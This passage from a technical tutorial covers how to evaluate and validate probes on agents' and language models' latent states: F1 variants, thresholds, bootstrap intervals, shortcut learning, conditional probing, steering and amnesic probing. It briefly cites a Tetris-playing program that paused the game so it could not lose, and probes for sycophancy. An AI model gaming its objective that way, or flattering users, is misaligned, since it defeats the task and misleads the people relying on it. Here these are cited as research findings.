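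Macro-F1 measures how well the probe does on a typical relation, while micro-F1 measures how well it does on the facts as they occur in the data. Macro-F1 is better for supporting a claim that an agent represents the relations of its world, including the map, because it shows the failure on "north_of". Micro-F1 is better for estimating how reliable a typical decoded fact is. *Weighted F1*, the mean of the relations' F1 scores weighted by how often each relation occurs, is 0.80 here, close to micro-F1.

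*Revisiting Sentiment Analysis for Software Engineering* (2023) describes micro-F1 as emphasising overall accuracy. Opitz (2024) proves in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* that micro-F1 equals accuracy when every example has exactly one label. They differ for a relation probe that gives several yes-or-no answers per pair, because accuracy counts correct "no" answers and micro-F1 doesn't.

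Macro-F1 weights every relation equally, so it is sensitive to rare ones. If the probe found one more of the ten "north_of" pairs, the F1 for that relation would rise from 0.17 to 0.31. Macro-F1 would rise by almost five points, but micro-F1 would rise by only 0.6 points.

### Other quantities called macro-F1

Some papers compute mean precision and mean recall over the labels, then take the harmonic mean of the two. In the example, mean precision is 0.73 and mean recall is 0.60, so this version gives 0.66 instead of 0.62. *Metrics for Multi-Class Classification* (2020) and *Medical Code Prediction from Discharge Summary* (2021) define macro-F1 this way, while *Revisiting Sentiment Analysis for Software Engineering* averages the F1 scores.

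*Macro F1 and Macro F1* (Opitz and Burst, 2019) proves that the F1 of the averages is never lower than the average of the F1 scores and can exceed it by up to 0.5. The gap is widest when some labels have high precision and low recall and others have the reverse. In one of the paper's examples, a classifier labels 100 items of class a and 10,100 items of class b. It assigns all the class a items to a, but also 10,000 of the class b items.

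| Class | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.02 |
| b | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Mean | 0.505 | 0.505 | 0.02 |

The average of the F1 scores is 0.02, as expected for a classifier that is nearly always wrong, but the F1 of the averages is 0.505. Opitz and Burst also show that the two formulas can rank classifiers differently. They recommend using the average of the F1 scores, or at least stating which formula was used.

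Opitz examined 42 papers on classification contests in language processing, and only 23.8% of them gave a formula for the metric. Macro-F1 was the most common metric. One contest team reported that it had developed its system with one version of macro-F1 before learning that the organisers used the other.

Per-example F1 averages over examples instead of labels. For each pair, it compares the relations the probe predicts with those that hold. If only "at" holds and the probe predicts "at" and "in", that pair has one true positive and one false positive, so its F1 is 2/3. When no relation holds and the probe predicts none, the formula gives 0/0, and the researcher has to decide whether to count this as 1 or 0.

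GATA's F1 scores were probably of this kind. Adhikari and colleagues describe them as macro-averaged over all predictions but give no formula. With random graphs, the probe's F1 on negative pairs was 0.99, which can't be a mean over relations. No relation holds for any negative pair, so a relation's F1 is 0 if the probe ever predicts it for a negative pair and 0/0 if it never does. Even if 0/0 counts as 1, the mean over ten relations must be a multiple of 0.1.

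Per-example F1 with 0/0 counted as 1 fits the reported scores. On a negative pair, it is 1 if the probe reports nothing and 0 otherwise, the same as exact match. The reported F1 and exact match agree on negative pairs for all five inputs on the test games and for three of the five on the training games. The other two differ by 0.01, which this definition doesn't explain, so it remains an inference that F1 was computed this way.

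If the inference is right, the gap between F1 and exact match on positive pairs is partial credit. For the belief graph trained by observation generation, exact match was 0.70 and F1 was 0.72, so partial credit added 0.02. If each partly correct pair earned 2/3, about three pairs in every hundred were partly correct, and the probe reported no correct relation for the other 27 it got wrong.

Li, Nye and Andreas also report an F1 averaged over examples, but each of their examples is a whole state. For true facts in TextWorld, BART's probe scored 96.4, compared with 87.2 for random weights, 84.4 for predicting the most frequent final state and 75.3 for predicting no change. On the same predictions, BART's lead over random weights is 9 points by this measure and 37 by state exact match. The lead is smaller by F1 because F1 gives credit for every correct fact, and most facts in these games are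 easy to predict.

### When most pairs are unrelated

Suppose a test set has 1,000 pairs. Of these, 950 are unrelated and 50 have exactly one of ten relations, with every relation occurring at least once. A probe that always predicts "no relation" would get the following scores.

| Measure | Score |
|---|---|
| Share of the 10,000 single answers that are right | 0.995 |
| Exact match | 0.95 |
| Per-example F1, with 0/0 counted as 1 | 0.95 |
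| Mean of the F1 for "related" and the F1 for "unrelated" | 0.49 |
| Per-example F1, with 0/0 counted as 0 | 0.00 |
| Macro-F1 over the ten relations | 0.00 |

This probe has no true positives, so its macro-F1 over the relations is zero. Macro-F1 can also depend on which version of the formula is used. Opitz and Burst had classifiers guess at random between two classes on data in which one class made up 95% of the examples. Such guessing gives an F1 of about 0.50 when computed from average precision and average recall, but the average of the two classes' F1 scores is about 0.37 because the rare class's F1 is only 0.09.

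F1 still depends on the ratio of related to unrelated pairs. A probe might find the right relation for 70% of related pairs, report nothing for the other 30%, and report a false relation for 14% of unrelated pairs. With 50 pairs of each kind, it has 35 true positives, 7 false positives and 15 false negatives, which gives a micro-F1 of 0.76. With 950 unrelated pairs instead of 50, the same probe has 133 false positives and its micro-F1 drops to 0.32, but its exact match rises.

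Recall doesn't have this problem, because it is computed within one class. Opitz shows that macro recall, the mean of each class's recall, stays the same when the classes become more or less common. It equals the accuracy the classifier would have if all classes were equally common. With n classes, random guessing always gives a macro recall of 1/n.

Recall also allows predictions about new data if the pairs within each class stay similar. Given the rates of 70% and 14%, the probe's precision would be 0.83 with equal numbers of pairs in each class and 0.21 with 950 unrelated pairs. A researcher can't calculate those rates from the precision on one dataset alone.

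### The decision threshold and AUROC

A probe gives a probability for each relation, and a threshold, usually 0.5, turns it into a yes or a no. If the probabilities are accurate, that threshold minimises the number of wrong answers, but it doesn't maximise F1.

The threshold that maximizes F1 follows from the formula F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN). The denominator is the number of pairs for which the probe predicts the relation plus the number for which the relation holds. If the probe predicts the relation for one more pair, and the relation holds for that pair with probability p, the numerator rises by 2p on average and the denominator by 1. This raises F1 only if 2p is greater than the current F1. The best threshold is therefore half of the best F1 the probe can reach, so it is never above 0.5.

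In the example with three relations, the probe found only one "north_of" pair at a threshold of 0.5. Suppose lowering the threshold to 0.32 yields seven true positives, five false positives and three false negatives. The F1 for "north_of" is then 0.64, and macro-F1 rises from 0.62 to 0.78 without changing the probe's weights. Rare relations gain most from a lower threshold, because a probe that detects them only weakly seldom gives them a score above 0.5.

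The researcher should choose the thresholds on validation games and apply the same procedure to every baseline, because a lower threshold can also raise the score of an uninformed probe. If a relation holds for 20% of pairs, a probe on random numbers never reports it at a threshold of 0.5, so its F1 is 0. At a threshold of 0.1, the probe reports the relation for every pair, which gives a precision of 0.2, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.33. GATA's random graphs therefore scored 0 on positive pairs partly because of the threshold. Comparing an agent's tuned F1 of 0.40 with an untuned baseline of 0 would greatly exaggerate what the agent's state contributes.

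AUROC needs no threshold, because it depends only on how the probe ranks the pairs, and it isn't affected by the ratio of positives to negatives. It is useful alongside F1, and *Revisiting Sentiment Analysis for Software Engineering* reports both. A high AUROC with a low F1 suggests that the threshold is wrong, as with the Sudoku probes that ranked every digit correctly while their exact match fell towards zero.

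When a relation is rare, however, AUROC can be high even if many of the decoded facts are false. Suppose 50 pairs stand in a relation and 950 don't, and the probe ranks 48 unrelated pairs above all the related ones. Each related pair still outranks 95% of the unrelated ones, so AUROC is 0.95. But a threshold low enough to include all 50 related pairs also includes those 48 unrelated ones, so about half of the reported relations are false.

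### Confidence intervals from whole episodes

The usual formula for the error of a percentage doesn't apply to macro-F1, which isn't a simple average over pairs. It would also treat neighbouring steps of a game as independent. The bootstrap, a method that estimates uncertainty by resampling the data, can deal with both problems if the researcher resamples whole games:

1. From the 20 test games, draw 20 at random with replacement, so that some games appear twice and others not at all.
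2. Add up the true positives, false positives and false negatives for each relation over the drawn games, and compute macro-F1 from the totals.
3. Repeat this 2,000 times.
4. Take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

Rare relations can make these intervals very wide. Suppose all ten "north_of" pairs come from two of the 20 games, and the only one the probe found comes from the first. A resample leaves out the first game with probability (19/20)²⁰, or 36%, and the F1 for "north_of" then can't be above 0. It leaves out both games with probability (18/20)²⁰, or 12%. No "north_of" pairs then remain, and the F1 is 0/0 unless there is a false positive. The researcher has to choose a rule for such cases in advance. Leaving the relation out of the mean would raise macro-F1 to about 0.85 in those resamples, while counting it as 0 would lower it to about 0.57. Collecting more games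 that contain the relation is better than either rule.

To compare two agents on the same games, the researcher should draw the same games for both in each resample and record the difference between their scores. Some games are harder for every agent, and this difficulty largely cancels out in the difference. If both scores have a standard error of 3 points and a correlation of 0.8 across games, the standard error of the difference is √(9 + 9 − 2 × 0.8 × 9), or 1.9 points. Treating the scores as independent would give 4.2 points. A gap of three points, like the one between GATA's two belief graphs, would still be inconclusive, but less so than it appears from the separate intervals.

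The right unit to resample is sometimes the game world rather than the episode. The TextWorld test of Li, Nye and Andreas used 500 game records, but these came from only nine generated worlds. Records from the same world share its objects and their starting places, so the bootstrap should resample the nine worlds. With so few units, it becomes unreliable and tends to give intervals that are too narrow. These intervals also reflect only the variation due to the choice of test games. Measuring how much the score varies with the agent's training requires training and probing several agents.

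### What a results table should state

Opitz recommends giving every metric's formula, reporting more than one number, and listing the recall for each class when there are only a few classes. A 2017 contest to classify tweets as positive, negative or neutral shows why. The official measure was macro recall, and one of the two joint winners had recalls of 88%, 51% and 65% on the three classes. The fifth-place system had recalls of 70%, 64% and 67%, and the highest accuracy of the top eight. Anyone who needed steady performance on all classes might have preferred it.

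For the probe with three relations, a note under the table could read:

Exact match is the share of ordered pairs with all three answers right, reported separately for related and unrelated pairs. Macro-F1 is the mean of the three per-relation F1 scores, each computed from counts pooled over the test games. The test set has 100 related and 100 unrelated pairs from 20 games new to both the agent and the probe. All probes, including those for the baselines, use a threshold of 0.5. The 95% intervals come from resampling whole games 2,000 times for one trained agent.

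The table should list the true positives, false positives and false negatives for each relation, for the agent and both baselines. Readers can then calculate micro-F1, weighted F1, and macro-F1 by either formula. They can't calculate exact match or per-example F1 from these counts, because both depend on which errors fall on the same pair.

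## Shortcuts that raise the score and how to expose them

A probe can reach a high macro-F1 on new games without detecting the fact named in its label. Suppose in nearly every game the player picks up the knife on entering the kitchen and puts it down on leaving. A probe for "the player holds the knife" can then succeed by detecting that the player is in the kitchen. Being in the kitchen is a shortcut, meaning a different fact that correlates with the label in the data.

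Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard tests but fail under more demanding conditions. In their simplest example, a small network learned to tell stars from moons. In the training images, stars appeared only in the top right or bottom left, and moons only in the other two corners. The network classified new images with the same layout correctly, but its accuracy fell to chance when location no longer predicted shape, because it had learned to classify by location. Images with the original layout couldn't reveal this, since a rule based on location and a rule based on shape give the same answers on them.

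Keeping whole games out of the probe's training data has the same limitation. It stops the probe from recognising a particular game, but not from using a cue that all the games share.

### The probe's shortcut or the agent's

A probe can take a shortcut even if the network represents the fact properly. Yoshida, Kudo and colleagues (2026), in *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail*, trained linear probes on models that answer questions about diagrams. One probe had to name the colour of node A from the activations for a single patch of the image. In pilot runs, probes were almost perfect on some patches because they reported a colour present in the patch without identifying node A. The researchers kept the models the same but added an equal number of diagrams in which the node was missing and the correct label was "absent". A coloured patch was then no longer enough to predict the label, and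 the problem went away.

An agent can also take a shortcut of its own. Geirhos and colleagues mention a program that was supposed to learn Tetris but learned to pause the game so it couldn't lose. In the cooking games, if the fridge is in the kitchen in every house the agent trained on, the agent may store only the kitchen's location. A probe for the fridge's location will then be right in any house with the fridge in the kitchen, even though the latent state doesn't encode the fridge's location separately.

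To tell the two apart, a researcher can collect states from houses where the fridge is sometimes in the pantry and train a new probe on them. If the old probe fails there and the new one succeeds, the state did contain the fridge's location and the old probe relied on the shortcut. If both fail, the agent probably never represented the location separately. This second conclusion is less certain, because an unfamiliar house may disturb the agent in other ways.

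Shortcuts by the probe seem common. *Probing the Probes* (2025) reports that linear probes for concepts often reach high accuracy while relying heavily on spurious correlations. It compares each probe with a deliberately misaligned one, trained to detect features that accompany the concept but aren't necessary for it.

### Habits of pairs and habits of time

Some pairs of entities are nearly always related. Suppose the knife is in the kitchen in 80% of the test rows and the agent's probe scores 84%, only 4 points above the majority baseline. Scoring the typical rows (knife in the kitchen) and the atypical rows (knife elsewhere) separately helps show how the probe reached that score. A probe that reads the knife's location might score 84% on each group, while one that mostly answers "kitchen" might get all the typical rows right and a fifth of the atypical ones, which also averages 84% (0.8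 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.2).

A probe can also exploit the time step, since a recurrent state usually contains some trace of how much time has passed. A position-only baseline measures how well a classifier can score given only the step number, the episode length and the ratio of the two. With a single weight on the step number, the predicted probability can only rise or only fall over the episode, so for a fact that holds in mid-game the baseline needs a separate input for each band of steps.

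The researcher can also score the agent's probe within each band, where time hardly varies. *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (2026) does this for probes that identify which operation a language model performs as it reasons, such as breaking a problem into parts. On Qwen3-8B, the average AUROC was between 0.916 and 0.973 in each fifth of the chain of reasoning. So position in the chain, at least when measured in fifths, can't account for the score.

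### Facts in plain view and words in the transcript

An observation-only baseline trains the same kind of probe on the current observation, without the agent's memory. Suppose that 60 of 100 yes-or-no facts are visible in the current room and the other 40 have to be remembered. The baseline can read the 60 and guess half of the other 40 correctly, for a score of 80%. If an agent's probe scores 84% and gets every visible fact right, it gets only 24 of the other 40 right, or 60%, and most of its score comes from the current observation.

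Mouseli and Moayedi (2026), in *Computation, Not Memory*, designed a task in which the current observation doesn't give the answer. A language-model agent manages four files, and the first observation lists which are locked. After the agent's second, fourth and sixth commands, a background job flips one file's lock and names the file but not its new state. The agent has to combine these notices with the original list to work out which files are locked.

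Even here, a stale copy of the list scores fairly well. If the job is equally likely to pick any file and the agent doesn't change the locks, the original value is still right for 75% of files after one flip, 62.5% after two and 56% after three. Facts that have changed since the agent last saw them stated therefore need a separate score. When Mouseli and Moayedi asked their models about the locks without letting them reason, the answers were less reliable after flips, and Qwen3-8B's answers favoured the outdated value.

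With language models, individual words can also reveal the label. The usual text-only baseline is a linear classifier on TF-IDF features, which count the words in a text and give less weight to words that occur in many texts. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) compared this baseline with activation probes for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. On responses by Gemma-3-12B, the baseline had an AUROC of 0.97 for factual questions and 0.91 for opinions, and the probes were only 0.01 to 0.03 better. For Llama-3.1-8B, the probes were better by 0.03 to 0.08.

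The text baseline isn't always this close. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025), the best classifier based on word statistics did significantly worse than the activation probe. The size and meaning of a probe's lead depend on the text the baseline receives. *Why2Speak* (2026) studied a model that decides whether to act or abstain, and found that probes beat a prompt classifier only modestly before the model reasoned but substantially afterwards. By then the model had written its reasoning, which might state the decision, so a baseline for the later probe should receive that text too.

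*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) turns such comparisons into the rule that a probe is evidence of information inside the model only to the extent that it beats the strongest baseline with no access to the activations. The rule is sensible, but word counts are a weak baseline. "The cook took the knife from the kitchen to the pantry" and "the cook took the knife from the pantry to the kitchen" contain exactly the same words, so a baseline that counts single words can't tell them apart. Any network that preserves word order might, even if it has learned nothing about knives.

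### Variables that move together

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) prove in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that a probe may use a correlated cue even when the fact itself is perfectly readable. Their proof concerns the max-margin classifier, whose boundary leaves the widest possible gap between the two classes. A logistic probe approaches this classifier on data that a linear boundary can separate, given enough training and no penalty on the weights.

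Suppose one latent number, k, is +1 when the knife is in the kitchen and −1 when it isn't. Another, c, is +2 when the player is in the kitchen and −2 otherwise. In the training data, the player always carries the knife, so the only states (k, c) are (1, 2) and (−1, −2). A boundary based on k alone is at a distance of 1 from each state. A probe that maximizes this distance uses the score k + 2c instead, which puts the boundary √5 ≈ 2.24 from each state. If the player now leaves the kitchen without the knife, the state is (1, −2) and the score is 1 − 4 = −3. The probe wrongly predicts that the knife is not in the kitchen, even though k is still correct.

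Kumar and colleagues' proof requires that the correlated feature also separates the training examples closest to the boundary. A counterexample can break this condition. In this noiseless case, adding one correctly labelled state, (1, −2), to the training data reduces the best weight on c to zero. A penalised probe trained on thousands of noisy rows would need far more counterexamples. The test set should also contain all four combinations of knife and player, each scored separately.

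Rescaling the inputs reduces the problem. In the example, the cue c outweighed k because it varied twice as much. Standardising both changes the probe's score to k + c, so the state with the abandoned knife gets 0 instead of a confident wrong answer. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) also removes the correlations between inputs before fitting, which can make probes substantially more robust. But no rescaling can separate two variables that never differ in the data.

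### Conditional probing

Subtracting a baseline's score from the probe's score can hide what the latent state contributes. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, propose training two probes instead. One receives only the cheap cues B, and the other receives the cues and the latent state z together:

gain = score of probe on [B; z] − score of probe on [B; 0]

The zeros only keep the two inputs the same length. Because the second probe also has the cues, its improvement over the first measures what z adds to them, and z is not penalized for lacking information the cues already provide.

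In a hypothetical set of 100 yes-or-no questions, the cues determine the answers to 80 and give no information about the other 20. The latent state determines the answers to only those 20.

| Input to the probe | Right on the 80 | Right on the 20 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cues | 80 | 10 (guessing) | 90% |
| Latent state | 40 (guessing) | 20 | 60% |
| Both | 80 | 20 | 100% |

The conditional gain is +10 points, because the latent state provides the answers to all the questions that the cues leave open. Subtracting the separate scores gives −30 points, which wrongly suggests that the state is useless.

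Hewitt and colleagues applied conditional probing to ELMo, the language model from the control-task experiments, with the identity of each word as the shortcut. They measured how many bits of uncertainty about the word's part of speech a linear probe could remove. Subtraction gave 0.20 bits for layer 1 and 0.16 for layer 2. Conditional probing gave 0.22 and 0.20, so half of the apparent difference between the layers had come from information that the word itself supplied.

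The method accounts only for the cues that the researcher includes. A gain of zero doesn't show that the state lacks the fact, since the cues may already predict it completely. And when a probe receives thousands of activations along with a few cues, it can fit noise and do worse than a probe that receives only the cues, as happened in a study of a tool-using agent.

### Which tool call feeds which

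Sun and Kazakov probed Qwen3-32B, an open-weight language model, while it served customers of a simulated shop (*Tool-Call Dependency Structure is Linearly Decodable in LLM Agent Residual Streams*, 2026). The agent works through tool calls, which are commands to the shop's database. One call might look up a customer and return an order number, which a later call uses to fetch the order. They counted two calls as linked when at least four consecutive characters of the earlier call's output reappeared in the later call's arguments. They collected 1,129 pairs of calls from 105 complete runs (trajectories).

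The probe's input for each pair of calls came from the activations at the token just after each call. Averaging these over seven layers gives 5,120 numbers per call, or 10,240 for the pair. A logistic probe, tested on each trajectory after training on the other 104, reached an AUROC of 0.869, meaning it ranked a linked pair above an unlinked one in about 87 of 100 comparisons.

| Comparison | AUROC | Explanation it tests | Reported lead of the probe |
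|---|---|---|---|
| Same activations, random labels (average of 500 runs) | 0.491 | The probe can fit any labels | 0.378 |
| Position alone | 0.792 | The order of calls gives the links away | 0.0775 |
| Tool names and position | 0.823 | The agent follows a standard sequence | 0.041 |
| Surface text, tool names and position | 0.830 | Simple word overlap gives the links away | 0.039 |
| Untrained network with position | 0.738 | The architecture passes the links on | 0.131 |
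| MLP on the same activations | 0.866 | The links need a non-linear probe | 0.003 |

The probe looks far better against random labels than against the other baselines. The position baseline uses five numbers, which are the place of each of the two calls, the distance between them, the total number of calls, and the later call's place as a share of that total. It gets 79 of 100 comparisons right, and the 10,240 activations add about eight more (95% interval 3 to 13). Shop requests also tend to go from finding the customer to fetching the order to changing it, and adding the tool names to the baseline reduces the gain to about four.

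The surface-text baseline is weaker than it sounds. The label is a rule about overlap between outputs and arguments, so a program that applied the rule directly would score 1.0. The baseline scores 0.830 because its 36 features, which include a measure of this overlap, capture the rule poorly, not because the links are ambiguous in the text.

The lead over the untrained network probably exaggerates the effect of training. Position alone scores 0.792, but adding the untrained activations lowers the score to 0.738, and those activations alone score 0.755. The probe given both must have been fitting noise, since it could have done better by ignoring the activations. The 0.0775 is a safer estimate of what the trained activations add to position, though it may be slightly too low if the probe on the trained activations also fit noise.

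A stricter definition of a link supports the study's conclusion. Sun and Kazakov also labelled the pairs by requiring that a typed identifier, such as a customer number, pass from one call to the other. Under this rule, position scored only 0.658 and the probe 0.947, a gain of 0.289. However, the paper's pair counts need to be reconciled. The main text gives 286 linked pairs under the original rule, while the appendix gives 414. The stricter rule yields 312 pairs, supposedly a subset of the original ones, which is impossible if the original total was 286.

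The gain also varied with how predictable the order of calls was. In TaskBench, where the model writes its whole plan at once, position predicted indirect links (those that pass through an intermediate call) with an AUROC of 0.891, and the activations did not improve on that.

### Swapped values, emptied responses and patched activations

To test whether the probe followed particular identifiers or the structure of the links, Sun and Kazakov swapped an identifier in a call's output halfway through each trajectory and reran the agent from there. The median number of mismatches between the decoded links and the true ones was 1 both before and after the swap, and the effect size (the average change divided by its standard deviation) was 0.06. But only 32 of the 120 swaps affected a value that a later call was due to use, so the test could have missed a modest effect.

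Sun and Kazakov then replaced the whole response to the call with an empty result. This changed the decoded links in 53% of trajectories, with an effect size of 0.87. They take the contrast between 0.06 and 0.87 as their main evidence that the probe tracks structure.

However, the 0.06 is a change in the distance to the true links, while the 0.87 is a distance between two decoded sets. When measured by distance to the true links, as the swap was, emptying the response had an effect of 0.00. A second experiment on ComplexFuncBench, another set of tool-use tasks, is more convincing because it replayed the same later calls in every condition. The effect was 0.018 for swapped values and 0.70 for emptied responses. Sun and Kazakov acknowledge that emptying a response still changes the input much more than altering one identifier.

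Sun and Kazakov also tested whether the information travels through the network. They found 80 pairs of trajectories that began with the same sequence of tools but differed in one link, and copied the activations at the source call from one trajectory (the donor) into the other. At layer 57, this moved the probe's reading at a later, unaltered call towards the donor by 0.0082 on average, and the reading moved in that direction in 87.5% of the pairs. At layer 41, it moved away from the donor. The agent's next tool call never changed to match the donor's, so they claim only that the information propagates, not that it controls behaviour.

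### Linked pairs, or calls that others tend to use?

One shortcut remains that none of these comparisons excludes. Sun and Kazakov don't discuss it, and it is an inference from the formula of their probe. For an earlier call i and a later call j, with activations Hᵢ and Hⱼ, the score is

s(i, j) = a·Hᵢ + c·Hⱼ + b

This probe is additive, like the one that couldn't track the player between rooms, so it ranks the earlier calls in the same order for every later call. It can learn which calls tend to supply information and which tend to use it, but not which earlier call supplies information to a particular later call.

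These tendencies alone can produce a perfect score. Suppose the agent (1) looks up a customer, (2) fetches an order, (3) checks the customer's delivery options, and (4) exchanges an item. All the other calls use the result of call 1, only call 4 uses the result of call 2, and no call uses the result of call 3. Calls 1, 2 and 3 could then get source scores of 3, 1 and 0, and call 4 could get an extra point as a user of earlier results.

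| Pair | Linked | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | yes | 3 |
| 1 and 3 | yes | 3 |
| 1 and 4 | yes | 4 |
| 2 and 3 | no | 1 |
| 2 and 4 | yes | 2 |
| 3 and 4 | no | 1 |

Every linked pair outranks every unlinked one, so the AUROC is 1.0, although no score depends on the match between two particular calls.

Two results in the paper fit this explanation. First, a separate probe on the activations of single calls predicted whether any later call would use the output, with an AUROC of 0.884, so a call's tendency to be a source is easy to decode. Second, the MLP could have matched one call with another but did no better than the linear probe, though 1,129 pairs may have been too few to train it.

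The other tests don't count against this shortcut. A customer lookup still looks like a source after one identifier is swapped for another, but not after its response is emptied. The patch may have made the later call look more like one that uses earlier results. The probe's score fell to 0.724 when Sun and Kazakov exchanged the two calls' activations, but it would also fall if the probe had learned separate weights for sources and users.

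Crossed links would show whether the activations identify which calls are linked. Suppose the agent fetches two orders in calls 1 and 2, then changes the first order in call 3 and the second in call 4. The linked pairs are (1, 3) and (2, 4), and the unlinked ones are (1, 4) and (2, 3). The additive probe can't score both linked pairs above both unlinked ones, whatever the activations contain, but a probe that uses products of the two calls' activations can. Using all the products would require 5,120 × 5,120, or about 26 million, weights, but reducing each call's activations to 20 numbers first would leave only 400. In a conditional probing test, the baseline would receive the earlier call's source score and the later call's user score, and the larger probe would also receive the products. A clear gain over the baseline on crossed links from new trajectories would show that the activations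 identify the pair. Counting the crossed links in the existing 105 trajectories would show whether those data can support this test.

### Another agent's corridor

*Do Model-free RL Agents Represent Each Other's Intent?* (Cao, 2026) reports a small experiment on whether one agent tracks another's intentions. It lacks the simplest check, an observation-only baseline. Cao trained two agents in a nine-by-seven grid world. They start at the bottom, must reach goals at the ends of three corridors, and are penalized for colliding. Agent A knows its own goal but can work out agent B's only by watching B move.

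A linear probe on A's memory predicted which corridor B was heading for. Its macro-F1 rose from 0.344 at step 0, about what guessing among three corridors would give, to 0.903 at step 5. The score at step 0 is a useful control because it rules out cues that exist before B moves, such as B's starting position.

B's position could still explain the probe's score at the later steps. Once B stands in the left corridor, or directly below it, anyone who sees the grid can name the corridor. The probe may then be reading B's current location from A's memory rather than A's belief about where B intends to go. The post reports no score for a probe on the current grid alone. Conditional probing could compare a probe given B's current cell and last move with one that also gets A's memory. This comparison would be most informative at the steps before B's path commits it to one corridor.

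Cao is also cautious because adding the probe's weight vector to A's memory slightly shifted the probabilities of A's next action but didn't alter its longer course. Only the vector for the right-hand corridor had more effect than a random one. Cao suspects that the direction that best predicts B's corridor isn't the one A's policy uses.

Cao also calls the two agents' shared network weights a massive confound, since the decoded intent could be an artefact of the sharing. Sharing weights doesn't give A any information about which goal B received in a particular episode, and the score at step 0 is consistent with that. But it could make B unusually easy to predict, because B chooses its moves exactly as A would in its place. Cao therefore plans to train the agents with separate networks.

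## Testing whether the agent uses what the probe finds

Suppose a probe on an agent in a cooking game decodes the colour of every carpet the player has crossed and beats every baseline. No recipe depends on carpets, so the agent may encode the colours only because nothing in its training removed them.

*Probing the Probing Paradigm* (Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, 2020) measured how much unneeded information networks carry. This is the experiment from Belinkov's review in which the probed property never varied during training. The networks predicted whether one sentence follows from another. A small MLP probe recovered tense with 82.8% accuracy (chance is 50%) from a network trained only on past-tense sentences, compared with 82.9% from a network trained on the same amount of unrestricted data.

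Much of the information came from pretrained word vectors. When the networks started from random word vectors, the two accuracies fell to 63.1% and 63.8%. In another test, the networks had to decide whether two strings began with the same letter. Ravichander and colleagues inserted the letter c into a random half of the strings, and probes detected it well above chance. Networks with smaller hidden vectors did the task equally well but carried less information about the c. A large latent state is therefore more likely to contain facts that the agent doesn't need.

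Three kinds of intervention can test whether the agent uses such a fact.

### Moving the state along the probe's direction

The simplest intervention, often called steering, adds a multiple of the probe's weight vector to the latent state:

z′ = z + αw

Adding αw to the state raises the probe's score by α‖w‖². For example, the two-number probe with weights (1, −0.5) and no bias predicts that the knife is in the kitchen when the score is positive. The state (0, 2) scores −1, so the probe predicts that the knife is not in the kitchen. Since ‖w‖² is 1.25, an α of 1.6 moves the state to (1.6, 1.2) and raises the score by 2, to +1.

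If, when it needs the knife, the agent goes to the kitchen more often after this edit than after a random one, its behaviour depends on something that lies along the probe's direction. The probe's new score is not evidence of this, because the algebra of the edit guarantees it.

The random edit should have the same length as the real one. In a latent state of 512 numbers, a random edit typically changes the probe's score by about 4% as much as the real edit does (1/√512), so the random edit disturbs the agent equally but leaves the decoded fact almost unchanged. The researcher should draw several random directions and test several values of α, including values that keep the probe's score within its natural range.

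If steering has no effect, the agent may still use the fact. The edit may have been too small, or the agent may read the fact from another layer. The probe's direction can also be the wrong one to add to the state. Suppose k is +1 when the knife is in the kitchen and −1 otherwise, n is the number of rooms visited, and the latent state is (k + n, n). A probe with weights (1, −1) recovers k perfectly by subtracting n. But adding (1, −1) to the state raises k by 2 and also lowers n by 1. Adding (2, 0) instead changes only k. If n is unrelated to k, the researcher can find this direction by subtracting the average state without the knife in the kitchen from the average state with it.

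GATA would allow a fairly clean test, because in one version the action selector receives only the belief graph and the list of possible commands. The researcher would add a multiple of the probe's weights for "in" to the ten numbers for (knife, kitchen) and see which command the selector scores highest. The researcher would have to repeat the edit at every step, because the updater computes each new graph from its hidden vector.

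### Removing the decoded information

Instead of changing what the state encodes, a researcher can delete it. For a single probe direction, the deletion is a projection:

z′ = z − (w·z / ‖w‖²) w

With the same probe, the state (3, 2) has a score of 2 and becomes (1.4, 2.8), which has a score of 0. Every other state also ends up with a score of 0, so this probe can no longer tell the states apart. A new probe might still find the fact along another direction.

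In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) therefore repeat the step. They train a linear classifier, project out the directions it uses, train another on what remains, and so on until no classifier beats the majority guess by more than one point. They then measure how much worse the network does at its own task. Their network was BERT, a language model that predicts words and represents each one by 768 numbers.

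Removing any directions may make a network do worse, so the researchers also removed the same number of random directions. In these tests, BERT could see the word it had to predict.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Majority guess | Directions removed | Words right before | After random removal | After removing the property |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical dependency | 76.0 | 11.4 | 738 | 94.1 | 12.3 | 7.1 |
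| Part of speech, 45 types | 89.5 | 13.2 | 585 | 94.1 | 56.5 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 12 types | 92.3 | 31.8 | 264 | 94.1 | 89.7 | 61.9 |
| Named entities | 93.5 | 86.1 | 133 | 94.0 | 92.6 | 83.1 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 36 | 94.0 | 93.8 | 94.2 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 58.5 | 22 | 94.0 | 93.9 | 94.3 |

Removing grammatical dependency lowered BERT's accuracy by 87 points, the largest drop in the table, but this is weak evidence that BERT uses the information. The procedure deleted 738 of 768 directions, and deleting that many at random lowered accuracy by 82 points. The evidence is much stronger for part of speech with 12 types, where removal left accuracy 28 points lower than random removal did.

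In contrast, BERT predicted words slightly better without phrase boundaries, even though probes decoded them well. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how much removing the property hurt word prediction. The result for phrase boundaries changed when Elazar and colleagues hid the word to be predicted, as in BERT's original training. Removing phrase starts then lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.9%, and removing phrase ends lowered it to 56.2%. Random removal lowered it only to 57.5% and 57.3%, respectively. So BERT may use phrase boundaries slightly when it has to infer a word from its context.

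Removing a property can also delete other information that correlates with it. To check for this, Elazar and colleagues gave the correct label back to the network as an extra input and retrained the layers that follow the edit. Accuracy recovered fully for the 12 parts of speech but only to 73.8% for grammatical dependency, so the procedure had deleted more than the dependency information.

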